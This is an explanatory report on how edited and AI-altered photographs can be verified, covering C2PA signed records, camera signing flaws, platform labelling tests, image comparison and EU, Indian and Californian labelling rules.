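C2PA's guidance describes the results a checking tool can give. "Valid" means the record is intact and nobody has tampered with it or the picture since signing. "Trusted" means the signer is also on C2PA's list of approved signers. "No Content Credentials found" means the tool that made the file didn't add a record or something removed it later.

A trusted result therefore proves who signed the record and that the file has not changed since. The signer is usually the company behind the camera or program, not the person who used it, so a record signed by Adobe doesn't mean anyone at Adobe has looked at the picture.

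The signature doesn't prove that the record is complete. Adoption is opt-in (C2PA, 2025), and the specification encourages developers to let people choose which information to include. Someone can also alter a photograph in a program that keeps no record, then open the result in one that does. The new record would accurately show that the program opened a file with no earlier record, but a hurried reader might take the signature as a sign that the picture is genuine.

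A signature also does not prove that what a picture shows is true. The specification covers only whether the statements in a record belong to the file, have the correct form and are free from tampering, not whether the record is "good" or "bad". A camera can sign a photograph of a staged scene. If the White House had signed its altered picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest, the signature could have been valid, and it would have proved that the picture came from the White House, which was not in dispute.

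### A Nikon camera that signed an AI picture

Even a camera's signature on a new photograph can be wrong. On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the photographer Adam Horshack soon found a flaw in it and eventually got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. Checking tools accepted the picture as a genuine photograph.

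Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September, suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had already issued. Honest photographers who had used the feature in its first days lost their proof too, because Nikon could not tell their signatures from misused ones. The revocation had little effect at first, because the available verification tools did not check for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack made them do so, they rejected the pug image. Cameras that already had a certificate could also keep signing until their owners connected them to Nikon's online service.

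PetaPixel quotes Horshack saying that Nikon had done everything it could. Nearly a year later, in August 2026, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) reported that the authenticity service was still switched off.

### Phones and cameras in 2026

According to Women's Agenda's *Phones could soon prove photos are real*, Google began building C2PA records into its phone cameras in 2025, and Canon and Sony have added them to standalone cameras, as Nikon had. C2PA tests whether products implement the standard correctly. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest.

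On 2 December 2026, Sony opened its service to individual photographers, who can share the results of a check as a web page (Pageau, 2026, *Sony Electronics Expands Its Camera Authenticity Solution to Photographers*). According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* (2026), the cameras can also verify that the subject was three-dimensional, not a flat picture on a screen. The service covers still images only.

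Apple (2026) took a different approach with Reference Image, a camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro that it announced in September. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, describes how it works:

1. The user switches on the mode, and the sensor signs its raw data before the phone processes it.
2. The phone stores the signed data as a "digital negative".
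3. If the user chooses to develop the negative, Apple's servers check the signature and do the minimum processing needed to make a viewable picture. They then sign the result.
4. The user has an ordinary photograph, which they can edit freely, and a Reference Image that shows what the sensor captured.

Comparison with the original suits subtle semantic edits better than a list of actions does. A reader who has both pictures can see that the mayor was not smiling in the original, regardless of which program added the smile or what it recorded. The signature also covers an image large enough to be useful, not just a thumbnail.

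Gregory heads Witness, a human rights organisation that has campaigned for such cameras for more than a decade, and Apple briefed him before the launch. He praises the engineering but notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't state whether its fraud checks look for photographs of screens. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the same objection. Someone could display an altered picture on a good screen, photograph it and obtain a valid signature for the new photograph.

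The mode is also voluntary, and the owner decides whether anyone else sees the Reference Image. Someone who wants to deceive people will publish only the edited photograph.

### How platforms handle the record

Most people see pictures on social networks, so a record helps them only if the network displays it. In October 2025, Indicator, a publication about online deception, tested five platforms with 516 posts of AI-made images and videos, and the platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Andy Parsons, who leads content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

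In March 2026, Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 new images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the posts, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

Many of the failures came from incompatible formats. According to IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, OpenAI and Google put the code for an image's source in a signed C2PA manifest, while Meta put the same code in ordinary, unsigned photo metadata. LinkedIn read only the manifest, and Instagram apparently read only the ordinary metadata. Pinterest read both, but it missed Google's manifests because they used a different version of the standard from OpenAI's. IPTC recommends that AI companies put the code in both places.

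Indicator tested fully AI-made posts, so its figures don't measure how platforms treat a real photograph with one altered face. For such a photograph, a short label would be much less useful than the full edit record because the label, like a watermark, doesn't show what changed.

News sites seldom publish signed edit records. *Metawatch*, a project that checks images across websites, had found signed records in 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) by July 2026, according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*. Four of the 15 were on IPTC's own site. The main signature on each came from OpenAI, IPTC, Adobe or Canva rather than a camera maker. Thirteen records passed the check. One had an expired certificate, and the data in another had changed after signing, which usually happens when a website's servers recompress an image.

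C2PA advises people to be cautious about content with missing or invalid credentials. In IPTC's sample, this advice would apply to 99.8% of the images, so it would not help anyone choose which pictures to check.

### Finding, aligning and subtracting

A fact-checker can compare any edited photograph with the original, whether or not the editing tools kept a record. This requires an earlier copy, which the fact-checker usually finds through an image search engine.

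One simple way to match pictures is to shrink each one to a grid of 9 by 8 grey squares and record which square is brighter in each neighbouring pair along a row. This gives 64 bits, and two copies of a photograph should agree on nearly all of them even after compression. In a 4000 by 3000 photograph, each square covers about 444 by 375 pixels. An edit confined to a face of 300 by 400 pixels touches only a few squares, so most of the bits stay the same and the search still finds the original. Small edits are harder for many detectors to spot, but their originals are easier to find. Modern search engines use neural networks to calculate more elaborate codes on a similar principle.

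A copy rarely lines up with the original, because people crop and resize pictures before posting them. Software therefore looks for matching points, such as the corner of a window. Suppose two points are 1,000 and 3,000 pixels from the left edge in the original, and 450 and 1,450 in the copy. The distance between them has halved, so the copy is at half the scale. At that scale the nearer point should be at 500, so someone must have cropped 50 pixels from the left of the smaller picture, which equals 100 pixels in the original.

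The comparison fails if the two copies are not aligned first. On a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), a dark coat might have a value of 60 and the wall behind it 200. If the copies are two pixels out of line, the edge of the coat shows a difference of 140, much more than a faint tear would.

Once the pictures line up, the software subtracts one from the other pixel by pixel and displays the results as a difference map. Compression changes most pixels by a few levels, so the software hides differences below a threshold. A tear that brightens the skin from 150 to 180 stays visible with a threshold of 15 but disappears with a threshold of 40.

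Comparing a spliced edit with the original should produce a nearly blank difference map with one bright patch. A full regeneration produces faint differences everywhere, especially around hair and lettering, but a large change to a face should still stand out. This is a major advantage over forgery localisers, which lose the camera traces they depend on when an editor redraws the whole picture.

A person then has to interpret the map, which can also help with questions that are hard to settle by eye, such as Levy Armstrong's objection that the White House had darkened her skin. If her skin is darker in the White House version than in Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem's version, but the officers' skin and the background are not, the change was specific to her. If everything is darker by a similar amount, an overall exposure change would explain it.

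### When the photographs differ

Subtracting one image from another can isolate an edit only if both are copies of the same shot. Lead Stories compared the picture of the towering Chinese official with the Kremlin's copy of the same shot and with a different shot from Getty Images. Cameras in different places record different pixels even when nobody has edited anything, so the Getty photograph could help only for comparing the visible content.

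That second photograph is still valuable because the Kremlin has an interest in how tall Putin looks. In principle, it could have shortened the official before publishing its own version, and a difference map would not reveal this. A photograph from an independent photographer makes this much less likely, but a fact-checker should confirm that it isn't an official handout, since agencies distribute those too.

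A person standing closer to the camera looks taller, so comparing heights is reliable only if both people are at about the same distance from each camera.

### Automatic matching and description

Researchers at Adobe and the University of Surrey have automated much of this work. *Deep Image Comparator* (Black, Bui and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that matches a circulating picture, even an altered one, to its original in a database of trusted images. A neural network then aligns the two and marks the regions that editing changed. The researchers trained it to ignore differences from compression, noise, padding and resizing, which would show up if one image were simply subtracted from the other.

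*OSCAR-Net*, published the same year by an overlapping group, takes nearly the opposite approach. Its matching code tolerates compression and resizing but changes when an important detail of the scene changes, so an altered photograph should fail to match its original. This protects people from wrongly attributing a doctored picture to a trusted source. But a failed match is hard for a fact-checker to interpret, because a photograph missing from the database would give the same result. A search that still finds the original after an edit lets the fact-checker compare the two.

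A later system, *VIXEN* (2024), describes the difference between two images in a sentence. It learned from synthetic image pairs also used to train InstructPix2Pix, the model Tan and colleagues used for their semantic edits. A sentence such as "the woman is now crying" would be more useful to most readers than a bright patch on a map.

Automatic descriptions still need checking. The explanations in Nguyen and colleagues' training data usually identified the right change but often described flaws that were not there. Models therefore seem more reliable at describing what differs than at explaining how a viewer could have noticed it.

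Large databases also produce false matches. If a system compares a picture with 10 million others and wrongly matches one pair in a million, it will return about ten wrong candidates. Photographs taken a moment apart are especially confusing because a difference map between them would mark ordinary movement as editing.

C2PA's guidance includes a similar matching method. A company can store the signed record with a code calculated from the image's pixels, so that a checker can find the record after a platform has removed it from the file. A watermark can also point to a lost record.

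### Which version is the original?

As with the two versions of the arrest photograph, a difference map alone can't show which picture is genuine. If an official really wept at a hearing and a supporter used AI to remove the tears, then posted the result as "the original", the map would mark the same patch as if someone had added the tears. The date of posting helps somewhat, but a forger may post first.

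A signed camera record or a Reference Image could settle this if the camera's security held. The photographer's own files could too, because news photographers often shoot several frames a second, and real tears should also appear in the neighbouring frames. News agencies' archives can supply such frames with captions and times, and the agency is usually independent of the person who posted the altered picture. An agency can make mistakes or receive a doctored handout, so pictures from several photographers at the same event are a better safeguard than one archive.

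A reader sees a full signed record only if the camera signs the photograph, the photographer leaves the feature on, the editing program extends the record, and the platform displays it. If each step worked independently 67% of the time, the rate at which the best platforms labelled Indicator's posts, all four would work about 20% of the time. Someone who wants to deceive people can also remove the record by taking a screenshot.

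Comparing an image with its original does not require a chain of signed records, but it fails if the original has never left the editor's phone. Signed records could help if particular sources used them routinely. If a news agency signed every photograph it released, an unsigned picture circulating under its name would give a fact-checker a reason to search the agency's archive for the original.

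Neither method helps much when the photographer and the editor are the same person or organisation, as with the arrest photograph. If that photograph had come from a phone with Apple's new mode, the government would also have held the Reference Image and could have kept it private.

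## Ordinary retouching, false alarms and where rules draw the line

Detectors, watermarks and signed records can show, with varying success, that someone edited a photograph. An edit alone is weak evidence of deception, because harmless edits by people and their phones are common.

### What a detector of every edit would flag

This example assumes that, of 10,000 photographs on a social network, AI tools have harmlessly retouched 2,000, 20 contain a deceptive AI edit, and 7,980 are untouched. Nobody has measured the real mix. The detector flags 60.1% of edited photographs and 3.9% of untouched ones. Nguyen and colleagues measured these rates for their vision-language model that gives a verdict and boxes, on edits by the one editor in its training data.

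| Group | Photographs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessly retouched | 2,000 | 1,202 |
| Deceptively edited | 20 | 12 |
| Untouched | 7,980 | 311 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,525 |

Only 12 of the 1,525 flagged photographs (0.8%) are deceptive. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each flagged photograph would need about 127 hours to check them all, and would still miss the eight deceptive photographs that were not flagged.

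A better detector would hardly help, because only a fifth of the flags in the table are on untouched photographs, and most of the rest correctly detect edits that nobody minds. Even if a detector flagged all 2,020 edited photographs and nothing else, only 1% of the flagged photographs would be deceptive.

Changing the assumptions changes the result, but not enough to make the method useful. If deceptive edits were ten times as common, about 7% of the flagged photographs would be deceptive. If the detector caught only a tenth of the light retouching, the share would be about 2%. Adding a program that guesses whether an edit is harmful would not help if it did as badly as Nguyen and colleagues' model on unfamiliar types of edit. It would leave about 4 of the 12 deceptive edits and 464 of the 1,202 harmless ones flagged.

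The same detector is much more useful for checking photographs that people already doubt than for scanning a whole platform, as long as it can recognise the editing tool used. Suppose readers have complained about 100 pictures, of which 30 are deceptive, 20 harmlessly retouched and 50 untouched. The detector would flag about 32, and 18 of those (56%) would be deceptive.

### Edits that people don't think of as edits

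Many of the 2,000 retouched photographs would come from people who never opened an editing program. A phone typically takes several frames in quick succession, merges them, removes noise and sharpens the result before its owner sees the picture. Unless the owner saves the raw sensor data, the original file is already processed.

Some phones add detail that the lens did not capture. In March 2023 a Reddit user blurred a picture of the moon, displayed it on a computer screen and photographed the screen with a Samsung phone. The phone's photograph had crisp craters that the blurred picture lacked. Samsung explained that its software recognises the moon and enhances it.

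Google's Best Take, which came out later that year on the Pixel 8, lets the user replace a person's face in a group photograph with their face from another frame taken moments earlier or later. Each expression is real, but they may not have occurred at the same moment. Few people would object to this in a birthday photo, but at a memorial service it could show a mayor smiling during the eulogy, using a smile he gave a friend a few seconds earlier.

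### Enhanced pictures of the Minneapolis shootings

Enhancing a picture does the most damage when the picture is evidence. After federal officers shot and killed Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January 2026, people across the political spectrum shared what Huamani describes as a "deluge of AI-edited imagery."

Some of these pictures came from people who only wanted a clearer view. After Good's death, social media users asked AI tools, including X's chatbot Grok, to remove the mask of the officer who had shot her. The tools had no information about the covered part of his face, so they invented it, and people then circulated a wrong name for him. After Pretti's death, an AI-sharpened still from a video of the shooting, in which one officer had no head, spread widely, and Senator Dick Durbin displayed it on the Senate floor. Durbin's office said that staff had not realised the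 picture was altered, and that it regretted the mistake.

A face 12 pixels wide and 16 high in a video frame has 192 pixels. If software enlarges it to 300 by 400, the new image has 120,000, and the software must fill in more than 99% of them based on what faces usually look like. It does the same with a dark smear in someone's hand, which might become a phone or a gun.

Someone who sharpens such a frame with AI may only want it to be clearer, and the people who share it may believe every detail. The result is still a subtle semantic edit if a viewer mistakes an invented detail for a recorded one. A rule based on intent would miss this edit, but a rule against all AI enhancement would also cover every holiday photograph sharpened with AI.

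### Which edits an AI tool must mark in Europe

The European Union's AI Act tries to separate ordinary retouching from manipulation by whether an edit changes the image's meaning. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI tools to mark the tools' output in a machine-readable form, but exempts tools to the extent that they assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the input "or the semantics thereof". Article 50(4) requires people and organisations that use the tools professionally to disclose deepfakes.

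Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Tools on the market before then had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July gave them the extra time, according to another firm, Cooley. Pictures made before 2 August need no mark or label.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, give examples on both sides of the line:

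| Edit | Must the tool mark it? |
|---|---|
| Minor lightening, darkening or colour correction | No |
| Sharpening for clarity, or removing noise or red-eye | No |
| Deleting or obscuring a background | No |
| Adding, removing or replacing a person or object in a way that changes the meaning | Yes |
| Replacing a face or substantially modifying it | Yes |
| Altering someone's body shape or skin colour | Yes |
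| Extreme darkening that changes the picture's message | Yes |

Several of the altered political photographs would fit easily into this table. The edit to Georgie Purcell's body would need a mark if an AI tool made it, and so would the new face behind Trump on the tarmac. Darkening Nekima Levy Armstrong's skin would need one too, although slightly darkening the whole photograph would not.

The examples do not include an altered expression. Adding tears and an open mouth could count as substantially modifying a face, and would probably meet the Commission's general test of whether a change affects the content's "meaning, style or intent". A slight change is harder to classify. Turning a listener's eyes away from a speaker alters very few pixels, so a company could plausibly treat it as minor.

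Some of the exempt edits can also change meaning. The doctored photograph of the Victorian premier differed from the original only in the flags behind her, and software that deletes a background would delete any flags in it. Sharpening is exempt if it doesn't change the meaning, but someone who sharpens a blurred frame of a shooting has no clearer picture to show whether it did.

The May 2026 draft of the guidelines required marks on AI translations and on black-and-white photographs that AI had coloured, according to a summary by the law firm Covington. The final version exempts both.

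The guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment, which a company cannot make for millions of edits a day. The instruction "make it darker" could be exempt for a landscape but not for a portrait. A company that fails to mark an edit risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (whichever is lower for small firms), and faces no comparable risk for marking too much. Marking everything is therefore safest, so a narrow rule may lead companies to mark nearly every AI edit, and the marks would then not show which edits changed an image's meaning.

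### When the audience must be told

The duty to inform the audience applies to deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, things, places or events and that someone could wrongly take to be genuine or true. This covers a real photograph with one changed part as well as a wholly fabricated image.

The European Commission's definition of a deepfake does not require an intention to deceive, so a staff member who innocently published an enhanced still could have published a deepfake. Minor changes, such as cosmetic adjustments or removing a passer-by from the background, may fall outside the definition, depending on how they affect what viewers believe. The Commission is stricter about news photographs, where substantial edits to background details may mislead people.

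Satire gets lighter treatment, but it must still be disclosed in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The satire must be evident to the people who see the picture, and the Commission excludes ambiguous content. Where a picture both informs and entertains, the stricter rule applies. Trump's map of North America would probably pass as satire or provocation, but the picture of Levy Armstrong crying probably would not, since nothing in the post marked it as a joke.

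Under the guidelines, publishers must also consider everyone they can reasonably expect to see the picture, including children, elderly people and people who know little about AI. A picture that misleads these viewers may count as a deepfake even if experienced internet users recognise it as a meme. This is nearly the opposite of Zach Henry's defence of the White House, which relied on older relatives asking their children.

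Article 50(4) doesn't apply to personal, non-professional use, so a private citizen who posts a doctored picture of a neighbour on Facebook has no duty under it to disclose the edit. It also covers only AI, so someone who painted smiles on the detained wrestlers by hand would not have to disclose that either. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, partly fills the second gap. It includes prominent labels on deceptive images, whatever tool made them, among the measures that very large platforms can take to reduce the risks they pose to society.

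The Commission says the rule can apply to publishers outside Europe who post a deepfake on the open internet. The altered picture of Trump and Xi, posted in September 2026, could fall under it if AI made the changes and the post counted as professional use, though enforcing the rule against a foreign head of state would probably be difficult.

### What the European label records

The practical details are in a voluntary code that independent experts drafted for the Commission, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026). It generally requires image tools to use two kinds of mark, a signed record in the file and an invisible watermark. Neither mark has to record what the edit changed, though the code encourages companies to include the type of operation, such as removing an object. Checking tools can optionally show how much of a picture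 AI changed, and where. Without the optional information, the marks would not distinguish a brightened photograph from one with added tears.

The visible label follows the same pattern. It must contain the letters "AI", and the code encourages a second layer of information that could state, for example, that a face has changed. One of the three official icons, "Partially AI-Modified", is for authentic material that AI has turned into a deepfake. The law firm Philip Lee gives the example of a politician's face swapped into a real photograph. This label is more specific than the one in the false-memory experiment, but it still doesn't name the change. Bontcheva and colleagues also state that disclosure informs people about AI's role, not about whether to trust the content.

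They did not consider forensic detectors, which look for signs of AI without relying on a deliberate mark, "mature enough" to meet the law's requirements. Companies may offer them as an extra and restrict the results to verified experts. But the code may make watermarks easier to check, because it describes a "signpost", an openly documented mark that fact-checkers could use to identify the right company's detector.

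The European Commission (2026) reports that 266 organisations had signed the code by 18 November 2026. They include Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Adobe, Apple or Samsung, whose software edits a great many photographs. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show in some other way that they do.

### India and California

India's rules reach further in one respect, because they do not depend on the use of AI. Amendments to the country's Information Technology Rules, in force since 20 February 2026, cover images created or altered with a computer so that they appear real and show a person or event in a way that could pass for the real thing. That would include smiles added by hand to a photograph of detained wrestlers. Services that let people make such images must label them prominently, and large social networks must ask users to declare them and must check the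 answers by technical means.

The rules exempt routine or good-faith editing, such as colour adjustment and noise reduction, if it doesn't materially change the substance, context or meaning. Altering a person's expression would normally not be exempt. There is no exception for satire, so a photorealistic joke needs the same label as a forgery. A cartoon wouldn't need one because it doesn't look real.

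California's 2024 election law, AB 2839, was narrower. For a set period around elections, it banned certain deceptive images of candidates, among others, that showed them doing or saying things they had not, if the images were likely to harm their reputation or electoral chances. It exempted minor changes, such as to brightness, that didn't significantly affect the perceived meaning. Adding tears to a candidate's face might have counted, since weeping is arguably something a person does, but darkening their skin is harder to fit into the wording. Levy Armstrong was not a candidate, so the law would not have protected her in any case.

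The law allowed satire only with a label at least as large as the biggest other text in the picture or video. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris, sued. Federal judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024, partly because the label would have filled the whole screen of a video like Kohls's. In August 2025 he ruled that the law violated the constitutional right to free speech. The objection is much weaker when the required label is a small icon, but an American law on altered political pictures would still have to survive the same kind of challenge.

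### Meta's retreat from a broad label

In May 2024, Meta began adding a broad label, "Made with AI", to pictures on Facebook and Instagram, partly based on signals that editing programs leave in a file. Photographers soon complained that the label had appeared on real photographs after small corrections, such as removing a speck with an AI tool in Photoshop. These were true positives, since AI had edited the pictures, but many people would read "Made with AI" to mean that the scene was invented.

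Meta changed the wording to "AI info" in July 2024. In September it moved the label for AI-edited pictures into a menu, but kept it visible on fully AI-made ones. This solved the photographers' problem, but it also hid the label on real photographs with one false part, the kind of picture the change made hardest to notice.

YouTube's disclosure policy, also from 2024, relies on the uploader's judgement. Uploaders must disclose realistic content that they have meaningfully altered or generated, but not beauty filters or colour adjustments. Europe's Article 50 leaves that judgement to whoever used the AI tool. It does not require platforms that only distribute other people's pictures to label those pictures, though the European Commission encourages platforms to preserve existing marks.

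### A broad label or a narrow one

A broad label has the advantage that no one has to judge how an edit affects an image's meaning. Software can apply it automatically, editors cannot argue that a change was too small to count, and viewers can decide whether the edit matters. It would also have covered the enhanced stills from Minneapolis, whose makers may have seen no reason to disclose anything.

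However, a label for every AI edit would appear on 2,020 of the 10,000 photographs in the example, and 2,000 of those would be harmless. Viewers would have good reason to ignore it. It would also be unfair to a photographer who had removed a speck of dust, because the photograph would carry the same label as a forgery.

A narrow label stays informative because viewers who see it know that something important has changed. But somebody has to decide what is important, and the editor is usually the first person who can. In the example, the people behind the 20 deceptive edits are the least likely to label their pictures honestly. If none of them did, viewers might trust those pictures more because they had no label. Software could decide instead, but it would have to judge meaning, which current models do badly.

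Naming the change is a better compromise than either. Labels such as "brightness adjusted" and "expression changed" are short and don't require anyone to decide whether the edit is deceptive. Editing software could often write the description itself from the instruction it received. Such descriptions remain optional in Europe, and a screenshot or an uncooperative tool would remove them.

It would also work badly for enhancement. An accurate label on the sharpened still of Pretti's shooting would have needed to state that software had filled in missing detail and that nobody could tell from the picture which details were real.
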